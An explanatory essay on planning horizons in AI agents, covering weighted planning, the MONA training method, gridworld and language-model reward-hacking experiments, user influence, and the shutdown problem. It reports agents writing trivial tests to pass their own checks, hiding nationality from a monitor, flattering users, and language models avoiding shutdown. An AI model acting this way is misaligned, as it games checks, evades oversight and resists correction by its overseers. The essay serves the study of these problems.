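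A three-step planner compares the cost of entering now, 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5, with the cost of waiting one step first, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. It prefers to wait because that plan ends just before the step that costs 1.5. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it never enters the cycle. The same happens with any odd number of steps, including 101.

Schwenkel and colleagues solve this by reducing the weights steadily over the plan. With N steps, the weight of a cost k steps away is (N − k)/N, so a three-step planner uses weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. With these weights, entering the cycle now costs 1.5 and waiting costs 1.67, so the planner enters. They prove that, under standard conditions, the average cost approaches the best possible value as N grows. Unlike constructing a suitable terminal value, this method doesn't require the designer to know the best cycle or its length.

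Linear weights add up to (N + 1)/2, so over a long enough plan, the gains from a better cycle outweigh any one-time loss from reaching it. Geometric weights with a fixed γ don't guarantee this, because their sum is bounded and a large enough one-time loss can outweigh any later gains.

Giving later steps less weight also makes the planner count less of the slow damage. If the damage has a time constant of 1,000 steps, a planner using a 1,000-step plan counts 37% of it with weights that fall linearly and 63% with equal weights. With linear weights, the planner needs a plan of at least 216 steps, including the present one, to refuse the action that gains 100, compared with 107 steps with equal weights.

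## Is a short horizon safer?

A short-horizon agent gives almost no weight to later losses or gains, so it can empty a fishery. But it also has little incentive to arrange the future so that it can collect later rewards, which is the main reason to think that a short horizon could make an agent safer.

Suppose a pump controller's reward comes from a meter that records earnings, and running the pump earns 10 units an hour. The controller can instead spend an hour tampering with the meter, which earns nothing in that hour but makes the meter read 5 units too high in every later hour. Over 100 hours, tampering in the first hour loses 10 units and adds 495 units of false earnings, so training on the 100-hour total teaches the controller to tamper. If training counts only the current hour, the controller loses 10 units by tampering and gains nothing, so training discourages this even if the designers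 don't know it is possible.

Tampering with the meter is an example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps to earn the reward. They expect multi-step hacks to be harder to detect, because an agent can use early steps to undermine the evaluation of later ones or to reach situations that people don't understand.

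### Moving foresight into the reward

One-step training alone would also make the controller overdrive the pump, since the maintenance bill arrives fifty hours later. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps the one-step training but adds an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be later. In state s, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

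r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. No later reward enters the sum, so the discount factor is effectively 0.

An overseer who knows about bearing wear can give overdriving an approval of −20. Overdriving then scores 13 − 20 = −7 and normal speed scores 10, so the controller runs at normal speed. An overseer who doesn't know about the wear gives both actions the same approval, so the controller overdrives.

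The sum has the same form as a one-step rollout with a terminal value. An agent usually learns a terminal value from the rewards it later receives, including any from a meter it has tampered with. In MONA, the added number instead comes from an overseer, which must judge the action without observing what it led to. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts optimally despite its short horizon if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy. If the approval equals the value of that state under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert and may do better, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert.

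### Which events the agent has an incentive to control

The safety argument rests on a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. Farquhar and colleagues find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it influences. For a single decision, the agent has a control incentive over a quantity exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that quantity, to a reward in the agent's objective.

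With ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state. Each state affects a reward in the agent's total, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. With MONA, the objective for each action contains only the action's immediate reward and its approval. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect the objective, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

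The agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. The theorem also covers only what training rewards. Myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition, so a model could pursue a multi-step hack because of goals it acquired in some other way.

### Varying the horizon in a gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 unit for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in both boxes. If the intended route takes 6 steps and this hack takes 15, the intended route earns 0.94 and the hack earns 1.85. But an agent that counts reward from only the first few steps has no reason to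 block the camera.

The researchers calculated policies for optimization horizons from 1 step to the full 50-step episode. For approval, they used the value of each state under a policy that did the task as intended. In some tests, they added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the intended task, and hacking became more likely as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons often failed the task, those with somewhat longer horizons pushed in one box, and those with the longest horizons blocked the camera. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon agents needed to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed strongly without any hacking.

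The safe range of horizons depended on how complicated the hack was. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could have a longer horizon without hacking. The designer of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

An agent might avoid a hack only because it never discovers how to do it. To rule this out, the researchers started MONA training with a neural network that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch.

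### Language models that write their own tests

In a coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, had to turn a written problem into ten tests and then write a program that passed them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but it wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed.

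With ordinary training, the reward for the program also influenced how the agent learned to write tests. The agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same ratings and rewards, but the program's reward didn't affect how the agent learned to write tests. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced a higher measured reward, but MONA's short horizon led to better programs, as measured by high-quality held-out tests.

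The result depends partly on the rating model. Daniel Filan interviewed David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, on a podcast in 2025 and pointed out that trivial tests could get full marks if the overseer checked only for correctness. One-step training would then give the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests. Lindner agreed that training wouldn't push the agent away from trivial tests in that case, but he expected it wouldn't push the agent towards them either. He thought the rating model had probably favoured more thorough tests despite its instructions. The researchers hadn't tested an overseer that rewarded correctness alone.

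In another task, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

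The agent given ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the agent's score fell sharply. It had learned to pass on nationality in a form that the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality hardly affected its score.

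The monitor had little effect on this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the ordinary agent still passed the information on indirectly. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

### Hacking returns when approval depends on outcomes

One way to improve approval would be to base it on an action's observed outcome. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. Training still covered only one step, but the agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to decide by nationality.

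This is because the approval now depends on a later decision, which creates a path in the diagram of control incentives from the summary, through that decision, to the agent's objective. The agent can't coordinate with its own later self, but it can learn how the fixed model reacts.

Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. The safest kind rewards an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task without the agent. A less restrictive kind, which the researchers used in their main experiments, rewards an action if the overseer expects it to be useful when the agent continues. An overseer could also ask a prediction market, but its traders might correctly predict a high reward without objecting to the hack that would produce it. Approval depends most on outcomes when the overseer waits for the real rewards and adds them up, which makes MONA the same as ordinary training.

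An overseer who predicts outcomes instead of observing them can still approve the first step of a hack. Filan raised this objection, which he attributed to a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose a business agent proposes an unusual company structure. The overseer correctly predicts high profits but doesn't foresee that they will come from fraud, so approves the first step. The overseer would have had no reason to approve it without predicting the profits, and would have rejected it if they had also foreseen the fraud. Lindner accepted that this can happen but expected it to be uncommon, because the early steps of a hack usually look strange to people.

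In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval that a model had learned from examples in the gridworld. Two classifiers estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the chance that it belonged to the hack, respectively. The approval was the difference between these estimates.

| Training method | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
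| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data the original researchers released, so they don't independently replicate the full training runs. Heath trained the agents with learned approval for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack it. With more training, the agent could learn either the intended behaviour or the hack, so the zero in the last row isn't good evidence that learned approval is safe.

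### Hacks within a step and strategies beyond the overseer

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers without solving the problem. A chatbot can gain approval in a single reply by telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are often easier to detect, but this depends on how long a step is. If a step is a day of work, an agent has time to carry out a complicated hack within it.

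Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For a research agent, that might mean evaluating its approach after an hour instead of waiting a day for the result. This works less well for slow harms such as bearing wear, because the damage done within each step may look acceptable.

A designer can also lengthen the horizon without lengthening the step. One variant of MONA sums the agent's rewards over a limited number of steps and adds the overseer's approval at the end. Later rewards have no direct weight, but the agent has more opportunity to set up a hack that earns reward within those steps.

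A shorter horizon doesn't reduce hacking in every problem. The first step of a long hack may earn a good immediate reward, so an agent can take it by accident, and the rest of the hack may then be within its horizon. A longer horizon, like a higher γ, can also lower performance. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a one-step agent earns a total of 91 and a two-step agent earns −91.

The other main limitation is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that at first looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn that move, because the people approving its moves wouldn't have expected it to help.

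Filan doubted that this move was the best example, since Lee and the commentators took it seriously as soon as they saw it. People can often recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves, so approval may still allow an agent to become much better than its overseers. Filan suggested measuring this by training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement and testing how far it surpassed the amateur.

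### A short horizon can make an agent reckless

A short-horizon agent also has fewer reasons to be cautious. Besides ignoring slow damage, it may risk the rest of its run for a quick gain.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* gives the example of an AI assistant whose user ends the conversation if their total satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, very detailed one. The table shows the expected change in satisfaction when the user has 10 units left and the assistant plans for only one more round.

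| Choice | Possible results | True average | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 every time | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant can't lose more than the 10 units that remain, so it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10 and chooses the extreme answer. The user may have to bear the full loss. Rewarding the safe choice more would change the assistant's decision, but increasing the penalty for the worst result wouldn't, because the assistant's loss is already capped at 10.

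With a longer horizon, the assistant has more to lose if the conversation ends. It needs more than 20 units to survive a failed moderate answer, which takes 11 rounds of asking for detail. An extreme answer gets it there sooner, saving time worth about 60 units, but carries a 5% risk of ending the conversation. At about 7 units a round, the expected loss from that risk is about 35 units over 100 rounds and 70 over 200. This fits the paper's result that the assistant stops giving the risky answer somewhere between those two horizons.

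A *principal*, the person an agent acts for, who expects to rely on an assistant for 200 rounds could therefore find it reckless if its horizon is 100 rounds. The analysis assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly, so it doesn't show how often existing AI systems behave this way.

### Influence on users

An AI system rewarded for satisfying its user can benefit from making the user easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if a recommender showed him some. The first exposure earns −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it also changes his preferences, so further exposures earn 100 each. When the horizon is longer than two steps, the recommender's best policy is to always show him conspiracy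 theories.

A one-step recommender would count only the first loss, so it would leave Bob alone. But Carroll and colleagues consider the horizon a useful but imperfect way to limit influence, because shortening it can create other incentives to influence users. For example, suppose flattery raises a user's rating of a chatbot by 3 points now but encourages a bad decision that lowers a later rating by 10. A chatbot that counts both ratings would avoid flattery, while one that counts only the first would flatter the user.

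Another option is to judge every action by the user's original preferences. This removes the incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if he already was one, the recommender would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he was about to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for users whose preferences change. Each either allowed undesirable influence or made the agent too cautious to be practical.

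### Patience and willingness to shut down

A far-sighted agent may also have more reason to resist being turned off. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, more patient agents will give up more to influence whether the button gets pressed.

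Suppose an agent would receive an extra 100 units of reward ten steps from now if nobody pressed the button, and it can give up reward now to make sure that nobody does. It would give up at most 90 units with γ = 0.99, 35 with γ = 0.9, 0.1 with γ = 0.5, and none with γ = 0. A designer could therefore make the agent less willing to resist by lowering γ, but many useful tasks require patience. Even with γ = 0.5, the agent would still gain slightly from keeping the button unpressed, so it would resist if it could do so without giving up any reward.

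Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such results need further assumptions before they support claims about catastrophe. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens afterward. Thorstad contrasts this with a dog that wants to eat something but drops it when asked. If designers could give an agent a similar preference for complying with requests, it might be patient without resisting shutdown.

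Thorstad also questions the experimental evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to comply eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

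These tests don't measure the effect of patience. The models had instructions to finish the problems, so they could have avoided shutdown just to do that, without giving any weight to what happened after the task.

### Disagreements about facts and about costs

Experiments could help settle several of these disagreements. Lindner and Filan disagree about how often overseers would approve the first step of a hack without recognising where it leads. The published experiments can't settle this, because they used two-step language tasks and a small grid, and Lindner acknowledges that the team didn't achieve the realistic demonstrations it had hoped for. Experiments could also help show how far an agent can surpass the overseer who approves its actions, and whether longer training would make learned approval useful or bring hacking back. To study how the horizon affects an agent's response to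 shutdown, researchers could vary the horizon while keeping the agent's task and instructions the same.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Suppose a one-step agent with approval completed 20% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent but hacked its reward a tenth as often. The developer of a Go program would probably reject it, because the rules define winning exactly, so there is little to hack. The operator of a power grid might accept it, because even a rare hidden failure could do serious harm.

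In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for most systems of the time because they considered the possible harm limited, and they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures and didn't trust their monitor to catch them all. Thorstad calls the performance lost to such methods a "safety tax" and argues that whether to accept it depends partly on how strongly agents would resist shutdown. Developers may also disagree about the size of this loss if they measure performance differently, since in the coding task the training reward and the separate tests ranked the two methods in opposite orders.
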